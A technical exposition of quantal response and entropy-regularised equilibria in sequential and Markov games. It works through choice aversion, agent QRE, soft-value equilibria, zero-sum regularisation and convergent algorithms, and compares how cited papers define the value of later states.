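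The entropy bonus must cover only the player's choices, not chance events. Suppose two actions both pay 1, and one also triggers a coin toss that determines the next state but doesn't affect payoffs. The coin doesn't change the entropy of the player's choice, so the player takes each action half the time. If the bonus covered the entropy of the whole path, the action with the coin toss would get an extra log 2 at τ = 1, and the player would choose it with probability two thirds. Rawat and Rust note that rewarding path entropy makes the player seek risk. The two entropies are equal when only the player's choices are random.

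### Choice aversion

A player with soft values likes every addition to a menu, however bad, because each action adds a positive term inside the log-sum-exp. The player also likes having decisions to make. Suppose staying and leaving both have a payoff of 0, again with γ = 0.99 and τ = 1. With optimal or policy-based values, the player stays half the time. With soft values, being in the process has value 3.40, and the player stays with probability 0.967.

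Fudenberg and Strzalecki (2015), in *Dynamic Logit with Choice Aversion*, make this attitude a parameter. With the noise scale set to 1, they value a menu of n actions at

log Σ exp(Q(s, a)) − κ log n.

At κ = 0 this is the soft value, and a larger κ penalises large menus more. All actions in a menu share the penalty, so κ does not affect how the player chooses from it, only whether they want to face it. Fudenberg and Strzalecki prove that the model has two equivalent forms, one with Gumbel shocks and one with entropy. In the entropy form, κ = 1 describes a player who loses utility by choosing precisely and loses none by choosing uniformly. At κ = 1 the formula is also identical to the operator that Asadi and Littman had introduced for its stability.

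In one of their examples, a student chooses between work, which leads to one job later, and college, which leads to a choice of two. The student chooses college with probability 0.651 at κ = 0, 0.5 at κ = 1 and 0.349 at κ = 2 if all the jobs are equally good, college and work give the same utility in the meantime, and the discount factor is 0.9.

In general, the player welcomes another action in a menu of n if they would choose it with a probability above

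1 − (n/(n + 1))^κ.

At κ = 0 this threshold is zero, so the player welcomes every added action. At κ = 1 it is 1/(n + 1), so the player welcomes only actions that they would choose more often than an equal share. In the earlier menu, the player chooses the payoff of 0 with probability 0.269, so adding it to the payoff of 1 improves the menu if κ is below 0.45 and makes it worse if κ is above 0.45. In principle, researchers can measure such preferences from subscriptions. Fudenberg and Strzalecki calculate that, ignoring the price, someone who would skip one in four issues of a magazine prefers to subscribe, and so avoid deciding on each issue, if κ is above 0.415.

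No fixed κ reproduces policy-based values, because they subtract the entropy of the choice from the log-sum-exp, while κ multiplies the logarithm of the menu's size. The two penalties agree at κ = 1 if all actions are equally good. But adding an action worth −10 to a menu that contains only a payoff of 1 barely changes the policy-based value, since the player will almost never choose the new action by mistake, while the κ-adjusted value at κ = 1 falls from 1 to 0.307. The κ penalty therefore resembles the effort of considering each action more than a fear of choosing the wrong one.

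κ also affects when the player wants to decide. Suppose the player will receive one of two equally good prizes, each worth 0, in two steps' time, and can choose between them either one step from now or when the prize arrives. With a discount factor of 0.9 and κ = 0, the early decision is worth 0.9 · log 2 = 0.624 today and the late one 0.81 · log 2 = 0.561, so the player prefers to decide early. At κ = 2 both numbers become negative and the player prefers to wait. Fudenberg and Strzalecki prove that this holds for any menu: players with κ = 0 prefer early decisions, and players with κ above 1 prefer late ones. They say that they themselves would sometimes rather have one great option than the same option among several awful ones, but they knew of no data on how common such preferences are.

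A preference for early decisions is odd in a player who values flexibility, since waiting keeps options open. Frick, Iijima and Strzalecki (2019), in *Dynamic Random Utility*, trace it to the assumption that every action has its own shock, even one with no immediate consequences. Suppose the player can commit to prize A now, commit to prize B now, or wait one step and then choose, and the prize arrives on the same later date in every case. Both prizes are worth 0 and γ = 0.9. With soft values, each way of committing has weight 1 and waiting has weight 2^0.9 = 1.866, so the player waits with probability 0.483. If the shocks were instead tastes for the prizes that the player would discover in the next step, waiting would let them pick the prize they turned out to like better, so they would always wait.

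Frick and colleagues show that shocks to actions can give flexibility a negative value and distort estimates. When a consumer can buy one product now or save up and choose between two later, the standard method overestimates how much the consumer cares about the future if the shocks are really tastes for the products. But Fudenberg and Strzalecki point out that if only consumption had shocks, and people knew no more about their future tastes than the analyst does, everyone with the same average tastes would buy the same size can of tuna to eat later, whereas real purchases vary. A model in which people gradually discover their future tastes would avoid both problems, but it generally has no closed formula like the log-sum-exp.

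## Policy-based values: players who expect their own later mistakes

In 1998, McKelvey and Palfrey extended logit equilibrium to games with several moves, using policy-based values. In their agent quantal response equilibrium (AQRE), players forecast their own later decisions, like everyone else's, as noisy choices with known probabilities. The name comes from the standard device of splitting each player into agents, one for each information set where the player might move. Each agent has the player's payoffs but controls only one choice.

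For every player i, information set h and action a available there, the logit version requires

σ_i(a | h) = exp(λu_i(a, h)) / Σ exp(λu_i(b, h)),

with the sum over all actions b at h. Here u_i(a, h) is i's expected payoff at the end of the game if play has reached h, i takes a, and everyone, including i, then chooses with the probabilities σ. Shocks may decide which action an agent takes, but they are not part of u_i.

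### Working backwards

If everyone sees all earlier moves, we can calculate the equilibrium by working backward from the end of the game tree. Suppose A can enter a joint project or stay out. If A enters, B either quits or contributes, and if B contributes, A either finishes the project or spoils it.

| Outcome | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| A stays out | 1 | 0 |
| A enters, B quits | 0 | 1 |
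| A enters, B contributes, A finishes | 2 | 2 |
| A enters, B contributes, A spoils | 0 | 0 |

If the players never erred, A would enter, B would contribute and A would finish. With λ = 1, finishing at the last move is worth 2 more to A than spoiling, so A finishes with probability 0.881. Contributing is therefore worth 0.881 · 2 = 1.762 to B. This is 0.762 more than quitting, so B contributes with probability 0.682. Entering is worth 0.682 · 1.762 = 1.201 to A, only slightly more than the 1 from staying out, so A enters with probability 0.550.

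Each step uses only probabilities we already know, so a finite tree of this kind has exactly one logit AQRE for each λ. One-shot games can have several, because each player's choice depends on other players' choices, which we have not yet calculated.

The calculation becomes circular in the same way when a player can't tell which of several points play has reached. The player then needs beliefs about where they are. In AQRE, these beliefs follow from Bayes' rule. The player's belief that they are at a given point is the probability that play reaches that point, divided by the probability that it reaches the information set. In standard theory, the rule fails if equilibrium play never reaches the set, since both probabilities are zero. Goeree and colleagues point out that this can't happen in AQRE, because every action has a positive probability. The exception is an information set that play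 can reach only through a chance event of probability zero. Gambit then assumes that all points in the set are equally likely.

Beliefs at rarely reached information sets depend on how much worse some mistakes are than others. Suppose A can stay out, or enter through door X or door Y, and B sees only that A has entered. If X is worth 1 more to A than Y, the odds that A used X rather than Y are exp(λ) to 1, which is 2.7 to 1 at λ = 1 and 148 to 1 at λ = 5. This holds even if staying out is far better than both doors and A almost never enters.

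### The same game as a table of plans

Players could choose a complete plan at the start instead of making each decision when they reach it. The tree then becomes a one-shot game whose actions are plans, and the ordinary logit equilibrium applies. In the project game, a complete plan for A specifies a first move and a last move, so A has four plans. The two that begin with staying out always have the same result. Reduced plans treat these two as one, which leaves three: stay out, enter and finish, or enter and spoil.

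The next table compares the three versions at λ = 1. The last two columns give the probability of each choice once play has reached that decision.

| Version | A enters | B contributes | A finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree (AQRE) | 0.550 | 0.682 | 0.881 |
| Complete plans | 0.425 | 0.553 | 0.751 |
| Reduced plans | 0.606 | 0.578 | 0.761 |

One cause is the number of plans. At λ = 0 all plans are equally likely. A therefore enters half the time with complete plans but two thirds of the time with reduced plans, because two of the three reduced plans begin with entering.

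The other cause is that a plan's payoff averages over everything that might happen. In the tree, A decides whether to finish only after B has contributed, when a payoff of 2 is at stake. In the table, A's last move makes no difference if B quits. With reduced plans, finishing is therefore worth only about 1.16 more than spoiling, and A is more careless about it. Hu, Lin and colleagues (2025) identify the same two causes in *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games*. A player may plan carelessly for a last stage that play will hardly ever reach, but will choose carefully if play reaches it.

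Experimenters also have to choose between these versions, and asking subjects for whole plans is attractive because it records what they would do at points that play never reaches. Hu and colleagues had the same people play six centipede games, each with six stages, in all three versions. The games ended at stage 3.86 on average when people moved one at a time or chose complete plans, and at stage 4.00 when they chose reduced plans. The difference is small but statistically significant, and Nash equilibrium cannot explain it, because in equilibrium play stops immediately in every version.

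AQRE predicts later endings with reduced plans at low λ, since at λ = 0 the game ends immediately with probability one quarter instead of one half. It also predicts that, at every λ above zero, players behave differently when they choose complete plans than when they play one move at a time, but Hu and colleagues found a significant difference in only one of the six games. The pooled data fit better with a model in which players choose noisily and believe that others reason less deeply than they do.

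Computing an equilibrium over plans is hard because the number of plans grows exponentially with the size of the tree. *A Sequence-Form Path-Following Method for Selecting Normal-Form Perfect Equilibria* (Hou, Cao and colleagues, 2026) avoids listing the plans by working with the probabilities of sequences of moves. For two-player zero-sum games, *Large Scale Learning of Agent Rationality in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2019) uses an equivalent minimax problem in the same compact form. Neither method computes AQRE, because the players in both still respond to the payoffs of whole plans.

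### Redrawing the tree

Many game theorists hold that a solution should depend only on the reduced plans and their payoffs. Kohlberg and Mertens defended this invariance principle in 1986. Two trees with the same reduced plans give the players the same opportunities, so a perfectly rational player should not care which one an analyst has drawn.

AQRE violates the principle even in rock-paper-scissors, where a win pays 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. If both players choose among the three actions at once, each action has probability one third at every λ. In another version of the game, Row first decides whether to play rock and, if not, then chooses between paper and scissors. Column still sees nothing before choosing. Row has the same three options, but the logit AQRE at λ = 1 changes.

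| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either player, original game | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Row, redrawn game | 0.455 | 0.271 | 0.274 |
| Column, redrawn game | 0.330 | 0.395 | 0.274 |

Noise pulls the probabilities in Row's first decision toward one half, so Row plays rock too often. Column exploits this by playing paper more often, and Row now loses 0.022 per game on average. As λ grows, both versions approach the Nash equilibrium, in which each move has probability one third.

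It matters whether the tree merges a player's consecutive decisions into one, but other changes to the drawing are harmless. For example, the tree can show Column's hidden choice before or after Row's, since Row has the same beliefs about it either way. Battigalli explains in *Reduced strategies and cognitive hierarchies in the extensive and normal form* that merging also affects cognitive hierarchy models, in which players differ in how many steps ahead they reason.

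Whether this is a defect depends on what the tree represents. Suppose a player gets 2 for completing a task and 0 for abandoning it. With λ = 1, a player who has to confirm once completes the task with probability 0.881. With two confirmations the probability falls to 0.752, and with three to 0.615. If a computer requires three confirmations, the player has three chances to press the wrong button, and a theory of mistakes should take them into account. But if the player decides once and the analyst has drawn the decision in three steps, the 0.615 is an artefact of the drawing. McKelvey and Palfrey defended the dependence on the tree by showing that AQRE's predictions matched some of the differences that Schotter and colleagues had found in 1994 between games that were equivalent in this sense.

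### The limit as noise disappears

A sequential equilibrium consists of strategies and beliefs such that every player's strategy is optimal from each information set onward, and the beliefs are the limit of what Bayes' rule gives when every action has a small positive probability. It is stricter than Nash equilibrium because it excludes threats that a player would not carry out. In the project game, "A stays out because B would quit" is a Nash equilibrium but not a sequential one, since B would do better to contribute, given that A would then finish.

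If a sequence of logit AQREs converges as λ goes to infinity, its limit is a sequential equilibrium. As in one-shot games, the probability of any action that stays worse than another goes to zero. This holds even at information sets that play rarely reaches, because payoffs are measured from each information set onward. Beliefs follow from Bayes' rule at every finite λ, so their limits satisfy the consistency condition for sequential equilibrium.

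Most games with hidden information have several sequential equilibria. For almost all payoffs, the branch of logit AQREs that starts from uniform play at λ = 0 leads to exactly one of them, and McKelvey and Palfrey proposed that equilibrium as the prediction. They reported that this prediction matched behaviour in signalling experiments even where it conflicted with more standard ways of choosing an equilibrium.

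Turocy (2010), in *Computing sequential equilibria using agent quantal response equilibria*, showed how to follow the branch in practice, using logarithms of the probabilities. The final approach to the limit can be slow. In an example in Gambit's manual, which uses reduced plans, a probability that is approaching one half is still 0.500011 when λ passes one million. *A Characterization of Sequential Equilibrium through ε-Perfect γ-Sequential Equilibrium* (2025) reports games in which both Gambit and Turocy's method had trouble reaching the equilibrium with the desired accuracy, and proposes a different path.

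The selected equilibrium can also be strange. Pimienta and Shen (2010) discuss an example by Eric van Damme in which player 1 can make an easy choice or leave an identical one to player 2. A correct choice gives both players a payoff of 1, and a wrong choice gives both 0. Leaving the choice to player 2 is never better for player 1 than choosing correctly, and it is worse if player 2 errs. Player 1 can still do so in a sequential equilibrium, because neither player errs in that equilibrium.

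In the logit AQRE, player 1 expects to err as often as player 2 would, so the two first moves are equally good and player 1 gives up control half the time at every λ and in the limit. If player 2's prize for the correct choice were 2, player 2 would err less often than player 1, and at λ = 1 player 1 would leave the choice to player 2 with probability 0.537. The ordinary logit equilibrium over reduced plans does not guarantee a sensible limit either. Hou and colleagues use a variant with an added perturbation to ensure that the limit is normal-form perfect, a condition that rules out plans like giving up control in van Damme's game.

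### Markov games

Backward calculation needs a last move. Eibelshäuser and Poensgen extended the equilibrium in 2019 to Markov games that can go on forever. In a logit Markov QRE, the players' policies depend only on the current state and satisfy

π_i(a | s) = exp(λQ_i(s, a)) / Σ exp(λQ_i(b, s)),

where Q_i(s, a) is player i's action value after averaging over the other players' current actions. The value of a state inside Q_i is policy-based:

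V_i(s) = Σ π_i(a | s) Q_i(s, a).

They proved that every finite game with discounting has at least one such equilibrium. The one-shot argument applies once each profile of policies has definite values. With the policies fixed, the values solve a system of linear equations, one for each player and state. Discounting ensures that the system has exactly one solution, which changes continuously with the policies. The map from policies to values, and then through the softmax to new policies, is therefore continuous, so it has a fixed point by Brouwer's theorem.

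As λ goes to infinity, every limit of these equilibria is a Markov perfect equilibrium, in which each player's policy is a best response from every state, including states that play never reaches. At λ = 0 all players choose uniformly, so the linear equations give the only equilibrium. Eibelshäuser and Poensgen proved that a path of equilibria leads from there to a single Markov perfect equilibrium. Following this path is a way to compute an equilibrium and also a rule for choosing one. A method that follows a solution from an easy problem to a hard one is called a homotopy method.

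The path can turn back even with a single player, as it does in the earlier problem of staying or leaving, which has three self-consistent policies at λ = 1. The probability of staying starts at one half and reaches 0.79 at λ = 1.44, where the path turns back. The probability then rises to 0.998 as λ falls to 0.37, after which λ increases again and the probability approaches one. The path therefore passes through all three policies at λ = 1. A player whose precision rose steadily would jump at λ = 1.44 from leaving about one time in five to almost never leaving.

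The free program sGameSolver can follow such bends. Its manual shows it solving a randomly generated game with 64 states, two players and four actions per player in 15 seconds. It can also stop at chosen values of λ, which is useful when the noisy equilibrium itself is the prediction. sGameSolver's *Computing QRE for multiple lambdas* demonstrates this with a stag hunt. A later method by Eibelshäuser, Klockmann and colleagues (2023) replaces the logit noise with logarithmic penalties. It can search for several equilibria, but sGameSolver's manual describes the logit path as more robust.

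### Knowing about one's mistakes without being able to prevent them

Players in an AQRE know how often they will make mistakes later, but they can't commit to avoiding them. In the project game at λ = 1, A knows at the start that they will spoil the project 12 per cent of the time if they get that far. If A could rule this out and B knew it, B would contribute with probability 0.731, and entering would be worth 1.462 instead of 1.201. A would therefore give up as much as 0.261 in payoff beforehand for such a guarantee. More than a third of this gain comes from B, who has more reason to contribute when A is reliable. But unless the game tree includes the guarantee as a move, A can't resolve to be more careful later and can only stay out more often.

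This description is reasonable if the noise consists of mistakes and the player is experienced. People who have played a game many times have seen their own errors as well as other people's, and have probably learned from both. Accurate forecasts also raise a player's expected payoff, as in the earlier choice between a sure payoff and a menu.

The assumption is harder to defend when the noise consists of private tastes. A player who finishes or abandons a project depending on their mood gains something from following that mood, and policy-based values leave this gain out. The player would then predict their own behavior correctly but underestimate its value to them.

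AQRE also treats the noise at each decision as independent of the noise at earlier ones. If A enters the project even though entry was unlikely, B's forecast of A's final move does not change. This is reasonable if A entered by accident. But if A entered out of generosity or because A is generally careless, B should use the move to predict what A will do next, and A should expect B to do so. Modeling this would require player types with lasting differences that the other players learn about during the game.

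A person's λ may differ from move to move. Someone who foresees an important decision may prepare for it, sleep on it or ask for advice. The softmax already makes mistakes rarer when they lose more payoff, but it depends only on the payoffs at that decision and doesn't account for effort the player plans ahead. A model in which players choose how precise to be, and precision takes effort, could include such planning. The average payoff would then no longer be the right continuation value, because it leaves out the effort of being precise later.

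## Soft values: players for whom later noise is part of the payoff

Policy-based values leave out what a player gains by following a mood. In a soft-value equilibrium, players count that gain. They know how noisy their own later choices will be, as in AQRE, but they value each later decision by its log-sum-exp instead of its average payoff. For every player i, state s and action a,

π_i(a | s) = exp(Q_i(s, a)/τ) / Σ exp(Q_i(s, b)/τ),

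V_i(s) = τ log Σ exp(Q_i(s, b)/τ),

with both sums over player i's actions b. Here Q_i(s, a) is the payoff now plus γ times V_i at the next state, averaged over the other players' current actions and over chance. Noise in the other players' choices affects this average but adds no bonus of its own.

In the project game at λ = 1, A's last decision is between payoffs of 2 and 0. Its soft value is log(e² + 1) = 2.127, compared with an average payoff of 1.762. B has no further moves after contributing, so B still values that choice at 1.762 and contributes with probability 0.682. Entering is then worth 0.682 · 2.127 = 1.450 to A, who enters with probability 0.611 instead of 0.550.

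### AQRE with an entropy bonus

For a softmax policy, the log-sum-exp equals the average value plus τ times the entropy of the choice. The soft value of a state is therefore

V_i(s) = Σ π_i(a | s) Q_i(s, a) + τH(π_i(· | s)).

This is the policy-based value in a game that gives player i an extra payoff of τH(π_i(· | s)) on every visit to s. The player gets the bonus for the current state whichever action they take, so it cancels out of the current softmax. Bonuses at later states affect the choice because the player's action can change which states come next. Every soft-value equilibrium is therefore an AQRE of the game with these bonuses added to the payoffs.

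In the project game, A's last decision has an entropy of 0.365. If we add a fixed bonus of 0.365 to A's payoff whenever B contributes, A enters with probability 0.611 in the AQRE of the new game. But we can't specify the right bonuses before solving the game, because they depend on the policies the players end up using. An AQRE with other bonuses is not a soft-value equilibrium.

If no player moves more than once, no one has later bonuses to collect, so the two equilibria coincide. They also coincide if actions do not affect later states, as when the players repeat a one-shot game and their policies ignore the past.

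The bonus changes how much a player would give up for self-control. In the AQRE of the project game, A would give up as much as 0.261 in payoff for a guarantee, known to B, that A will finish the project. With soft values, the guarantee still makes B more likely to contribute, but it also replaces a decision that A values at 2.127 with a sure 2. Entering is worth 1.462 with the guarantee and 1.450 without it, so A would give up at most 0.012.

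With the others' policies fixed, a player with soft values maximises discounted payoffs plus entropy by playing the softmax at every state, as in the single-player problem, and so would not want to commit to any different policy. A soft-value equilibrium is therefore a Nash equilibrium of the entropy-regularised Markov game, in which each player's objective includes the entropy of their own choices.

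Unlike in AQRE, play does not become uniform as noise grows, because the bonus grows in proportion to τ and still matters when the payoffs no longer do. In the project game, A's probability of entering approaches 0.586 as λ goes to zero, because entering, unlike staying out, may lead to another decision. A program that traces soft-value equilibria as λ rises therefore can't always start from uniform play.

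### Firms with private shocks

Economists derive the same equations by assuming that players have private tastes or costs. *Sequential Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Games* (Victor Aguirregabiria and Pedro Mira, 2007) develops methods for estimating games of this kind and applies them to the entry and exit of firms in local retail markets in Chile.

Suppose several firms decide each period whether to operate in a market. Each firm sees a private shock to the payoff of each of its actions, perhaps because its rent or the manager's plans have changed. It does not see the other firms' shocks, but it knows how often they take each action in each state. By averaging over their actions, the firm can work out the expected payoff and next-state probabilities for each of its own actions. It then faces a single-player problem like the one in Rust's bus engine model. If the shocks are centred Gumbel,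 the firm's value function satisfies the soft Bellman equation and its choice probabilities are a softmax. In equilibrium, this holds for all firms at once.

The shocks must be private, independent across firms and new each period. If a firm's high costs lasted, its rivals could learn about them from its past behaviour, and the current state would no longer contain everything they need to know. If firms saw one another's shocks before choosing, each would respond to those shocks rather than to its rivals' average behaviour.

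Every finite game with discounting has at least one equilibrium. The fixed-point argument for policy-based values still applies, because a player's soft values are also unique once the other players' policies are fixed, and they change continuously with those policies.

The equilibrium need not be unique, because the contraction argument for soft values works for one player at a time. Suppose two firms are in a market that can support only one. A firm earns 1 per period if it is alone and loses 3 if both stay. A firm that leaves gets 0 and cannot return. With τ = 1 and γ = 0.9, being alone is worth about 10. While both firms are present, three pairs of policies satisfy the equilibrium equations.

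| Equilibrium | Firm 1 stays | Firm 2 stays |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 persists | 0.9999 | 0.050 |
| Firm 2 persists | 0.050 | 0.9999 |
| Neither gives way | 0.756 | 0.756 |

If firm 2 expects firm 1 to stay, firm 2 usually leaves, and that makes it worthwhile for firm 1 to stay. Each firm's values are unique given the other's policy, but more than one pair of policies can be an equilibrium. This makes payoffs harder to estimate, because the same payoffs predict different behaviour in different equilibria. Aguirregabiria and Mira's simplest method avoids solving the whole game by first estimating the firms' choice probabilities from the data. Each firm's decision is then a single-player problem with one solution.

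### The soft-Bellman equilibrium

*Soft-Bellman Equilibrium in Affine Markov Games* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2023) defines an equilibrium by the softmax and log-sum-exp equations with τ = 1. It presents this as a new solution concept, although economists already used the same value equation for games with private Gumbel shocks. The paper also identifies a class of games in which the equilibrium is unique under a checkable condition.

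In their games, each player moves through a separate set of states, and the others cannot affect these movements. The players interact only through payoffs. Let y_i be a list of how often player i expects to use each action in each state, with later uses discounted. Player i's payoffs for these state-action pairs are

r_i = b_i + Σ C_ij y_j,

where the sum runs over all players j. The vector b_i contains fixed payoffs, and the matrix C_ij describes how player j's behaviour changes them. For drivers, a negative entry could mean that a road becomes less attractive when player j uses it often. Each player treats the resulting payoffs as given.

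Chen and colleagues have each player choose the frequencies y_i directly instead of the policy. The expected payoff is a complicated function of the policy, because an early choice changes how often later choices arise, but it is at most quadratic in the frequencies, and the entropy bonus is concave in them. The frequencies only have to satisfy a linear constraint, which is that discounted visits to a state equal the probability of starting there plus discounted arrivals from other states. The conditions for the best frequencies are the soft-Bellman equations.

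Chen and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists if every C_ii is negative semidefinite, which makes each player's problem concave. This holds automatically if players' own behaviour does not affect their payoffs. For uniqueness, the matrix C made up of all the blocks C_ij must also satisfy C + Cᵀ ⪯ 0. This means that when players shift towards certain actions, those actions must not become more attractive on balance. Formally, for any change in the players' frequencies, the change for each state-action pair times the resulting change in its payoff, summed over all pairs and players, must never be positive.

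Suppose two drivers each choose once between two roads. If a road's payoff is −4 times the probability that the other driver takes it, the condition fails and the game has three equilibria. In one, both drivers take each road with probability 1/2. In the other two, the drivers favor different roads, and each takes their favored road with probability 0.979. If the payoff is instead −4 times the sum of both drivers' probabilities, the condition holds and only the first equilibrium remains. The condition is sufficient for uniqueness but not necessary. With −1 in place of −4 in the first version, the condition still fails, but the equilibrium is unique.

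To compute an equilibrium, Chen and colleagues minimise the squared errors in the equations, which are all zero at a solution. They also infer payoffs from observed behaviour. In their test, two predators chase a randomly moving prey on a five-by-five grid, and they compared their method with one that ignores how each player's behaviour affects the others' payoffs. Their fitted policies were at least a hundred times closer to the observed ones than the other method's, as measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

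Chen and colleagues remark that earlier definitions of Markov QRE do not use the log-sum-exp equation and so are inconsistent with soft-Bellman policies. Eibelshäuser and Poensgen's equilibrium, for example, uses the average instead. The definitions differ because they model the player differently, not because the earlier ones are wrong.

### Zero-sum games and the opponent's entropy

If we add each player's own entropy bonus to the payoffs of a two-player zero-sum Markov game, the game is no longer zero-sum. Savas, Ahmadi and colleagues (2019), in *Entropy-Regularized Stochastic Games*, keep the game zero-sum by also subtracting each player's bonus from the opponent's payoff. If μ is player 1's policy and ν is player 2's, the value to player 1 satisfies

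V(s) = max over μ, min over ν of [Σ μ(a)ν(b)Q(s, a, b) + τH(μ) − τH(ν)],

and the value to player 2 is −V(s).

In a one-shot game, the subtraction doesn't affect choices because players can't change the entropy of their opponent's policy. With several moves, they can steer towards states where the opponent has less freedom. Suppose player 1 can end the game with a payoff of 0 or let player 2 choose between two actions that also give 0. If each player gets only their own bonus, player 1 is indifferent and chooses each option half the time. With the subtraction and τ = 1, moving to player 2's choice lowers player 1's value by log 2, so player 1 lets player 2 choose with probability one third. Private tastes can't justify this reduction, since player 1 loses nothing if player 2 enjoys one of the actions.

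The subtraction makes the equilibrium unique. With the values of future states fixed, each state is a one-shot zero-sum game whose objective is strictly concave in μ and strictly convex in ν. By von Neumann's minimax theorem this game has a value, and because the concavity and convexity are strict, only one pair of policies is an equilibrium. If every entry of Q changes by at most Δ, the value of the one-shot game also changes by at most Δ, because either player could keep the old policy and lose no more than that. Discounting multiplies any change in future values by γ, so updating V is a contraction, and the equilibrium values and policies of the whole game are unique.

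If each player counts only their own bonus, a zero-sum game can have more than one soft-value equilibrium. Suppose every payoff is 0 and two players each choose A or B. If they match, each then chooses among 20 equivalent actions; otherwise the game ends. The later choice is worth τ log 20 to each player, so both prefer to match. At every τ, there are equilibria in which both choose A with probability 0.5, 0.929 or 0.071. If each player also subtracts the other's bonus, the bonuses cancel, the later stage is worth 0 to both, and the only equilibrium is to choose uniformly at random.

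Savas and colleagues also let the two players have different values of τ. A value still exists if one player is perfectly rational, though that player's policy may not be unique. They prove that neither player can do better by using the history of play as well as the current state.

Savas and colleagues include the entropy term because a player's model of the environment may be wrong. They tested this on a five-by-five grid where player 1 tries to reach a goal before player 2 catches them. The Nash policy always wins on the map the players used for planning, but never wins if there is an unexpected wall on its route. A policy computed with λ = 6 wins about 20 per cent of the time with that wall, but wins about 15 percentage points less often than the Nash policy on the original map. With a wall in a different place, it wins about 80 per cent of the time. The best λ in this example depends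 on where the wall is, which the player does not know.

### Algorithms that settle down

Repeated logit responses can fail to reach an equilibrium even when it is unique, as in the earlier game with unequal prizes. In matching pennies this happens whenever λ is above 1. Cen, Wei and Chi (2021) solve this in *Fast Policy Extragradient Methods for Competitive Games with Entropy Regularization* by taking smaller steps and predicting the opponent's next policy.

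Let η be the step size. Against an opponent's policy ν, player 1's new probability for action a is proportional to

μ(a)^(1 − ητ) · exp(ηu(a, ν)),

where μ(a) is the old probability and u(a, ν) is the expected payoff. With η = 1/τ, the old policy disappears and this is an ordinary logit response. Smaller steps keep part of the old policy. In each round, both players first calculate a trial policy against the opponent's current policy. They then return to their old policies and take the real step against the opponent's trial policy.

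In matching pennies with τ = 0.5 and η = 0.4, suppose both players show heads with probability 0.8. Player 1 wants to match and player 2 does not, so the trial probabilities are 0.830 and 0.652. The players then respond to these trial probabilities and move from 0.8 to 0.795 and 0.641. Player 1 takes into account that player 2 is about to show heads less often, which keeps the swings in their probabilities from growing.

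If no payoff in the one-shot game is larger than M in absolute value and η is at most 1/(τ + 2M), the KL divergence from the equilibrium after t rounds is at most

(1 − ητ)^t times its initial value.

This result concerns the last iterate, meaning the policies in the final round. Older methods often guarantee only that the average over all rounds converges, while the policies may keep cycling. In the example, M = 1 and each round reduces the divergence by at least 20 per cent, so at most 0.0014 per cent remains after 50 rounds. With τ = 0.01 and the largest permitted step, guaranteeing the same reduction takes about 2,240 rounds. Less noise brings the target closer to a Nash equilibrium but makes it slower to reach.

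For a Markov game, Cen, Wei and Chi apply this method to the one-shot game at every state, use the results to update the action values, and repeat. The error in the action values shrinks by a factor of γ per update, apart from errors in solving the one-shot games. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the number of rounds needed for an error of ε is roughly proportional to

log²(1/ε) / (τ(1 − γ)²),

apart from logarithmic factors, and it does not grow with the number of states. Cen, Chi and colleagues (2022), in *Faster Last-iterate Convergence of Policy Optimization in Zero-Sum Markov Games*, replace the two nested calculations with a single loop that updates policies quickly and values slowly. This is simpler to run, but their bound grows in proportion to the number of states and has (1 − γ)⁴ in the denominator.

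To update the values, the players must also share the entropy of their current policies, because each subtracts the other's entropy bonus. The 2022 paper ends with the question of whether the entropies could be dropped from the value calculation. Without them, any policies the calculation converged to would be an equilibrium with policy-based values, and the uniqueness proof would no longer apply.

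Both papers use the noisy equilibrium mainly as a way to approximate a Nash equilibrium. For any pair of policies, the value with entropy differs from the ordinary value by at most

τ(log|A| + log|B|)/(1 − γ),

where |A| and |B| are the numbers of actions. The minimax value of the regularised game is therefore within this distance of the Nash value. The same expression limits how much the two players could gain in total, in ordinary payoffs, if each switched to a best response against the other's equilibrium policy. With two actions each, γ = 0.99 and payoffs between 0 and 1, total discounted payoffs can reach 100. To keep the combined gain below 1, it is enough to set τ = 0.0072. The bound concerns payoffs and does not guarantee that the choice probabilities are close to those of any particular Nash equilibrium.

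### Two equilibria called QRE

McKelvey and Palfrey's 1998 equilibrium for games with several moves uses policy-based values, and so does Eibelshäuser and Poensgen's version for Markov games. Most work on entropy-regularised games also calls its equilibrium a quantal response equilibrium and cites McKelvey and Palfrey's 1995 paper, which is about one-shot games, where the difference between policy-based and soft values does not arise. As a result, the same name now refers to equilibria in Markov games with different values inside the softmax.

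*Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) defines the QRE of a zero-sum Markov game with a fixed number of steps. Its value equation adds a player's entropy and subtracts the opponent's. The equilibrium is unique.

The November 2026 monograph *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* includes a proposition headed "Quantal response is the multi-agent soft Bellman equation". The proof assumes one player and uses the log-sum-exp as the value of a state. This is correct for a player who counts later entropy as a benefit, but the one-shot definition of QRE requires only the softmax and does not specify the value of later states. With policy-based values, even a single player can satisfy the softmax condition without satisfying the soft Bellman equation, as in the problem of staying or leaving.

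In *EvoQRE*, Pham, Tran and colleagues (2026) use both kinds of value in a Markov game that simulates road traffic for testing self-driving cars. They define logit QRE using the average of the action values, without entropy, and prove that this equilibrium exists. They then state that the best policy for payoff plus entropy is the same as the logit response if the temperatures match. This is true for a single decision, but with several moves the action values in the two formulas differ by the later entropy bonuses. Their training algorithm uses the soft value of the next state, so it targets the soft-value equilibrium rather than the one they defined.

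Pham and colleagues' check on their result does not detect this. They measure the KL divergence between the trained policies and a softmax of the learned action values, and report a small average gap of 0.023. Policies can pass this test whichever value the learned action values contain. The simulated traffic may still be realistic, but the existence proof does not cover the equilibrium that the algorithm searches for.

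The next table lists what each work uses as the value of the next state.

| Work | Value of the next state |
|---|---|
| Eibelshäuser and Poensgen (2019) | Average payoff |
| Chen and colleagues | Average payoff plus own entropy |
| Savas and colleagues; Cen and colleagues (2021); Cen and colleagues (2022); *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* | Average payoff plus own entropy, minus the opponent's |
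| *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* | Average payoff plus own entropy, shown for one player |
| Pham and colleagues, definition | Average payoff |
| Pham and colleagues, algorithm | Soft value |

The difference between the values disappears as τ goes to zero, so it matters less to someone who only wants to approximate a Nash equilibrium.

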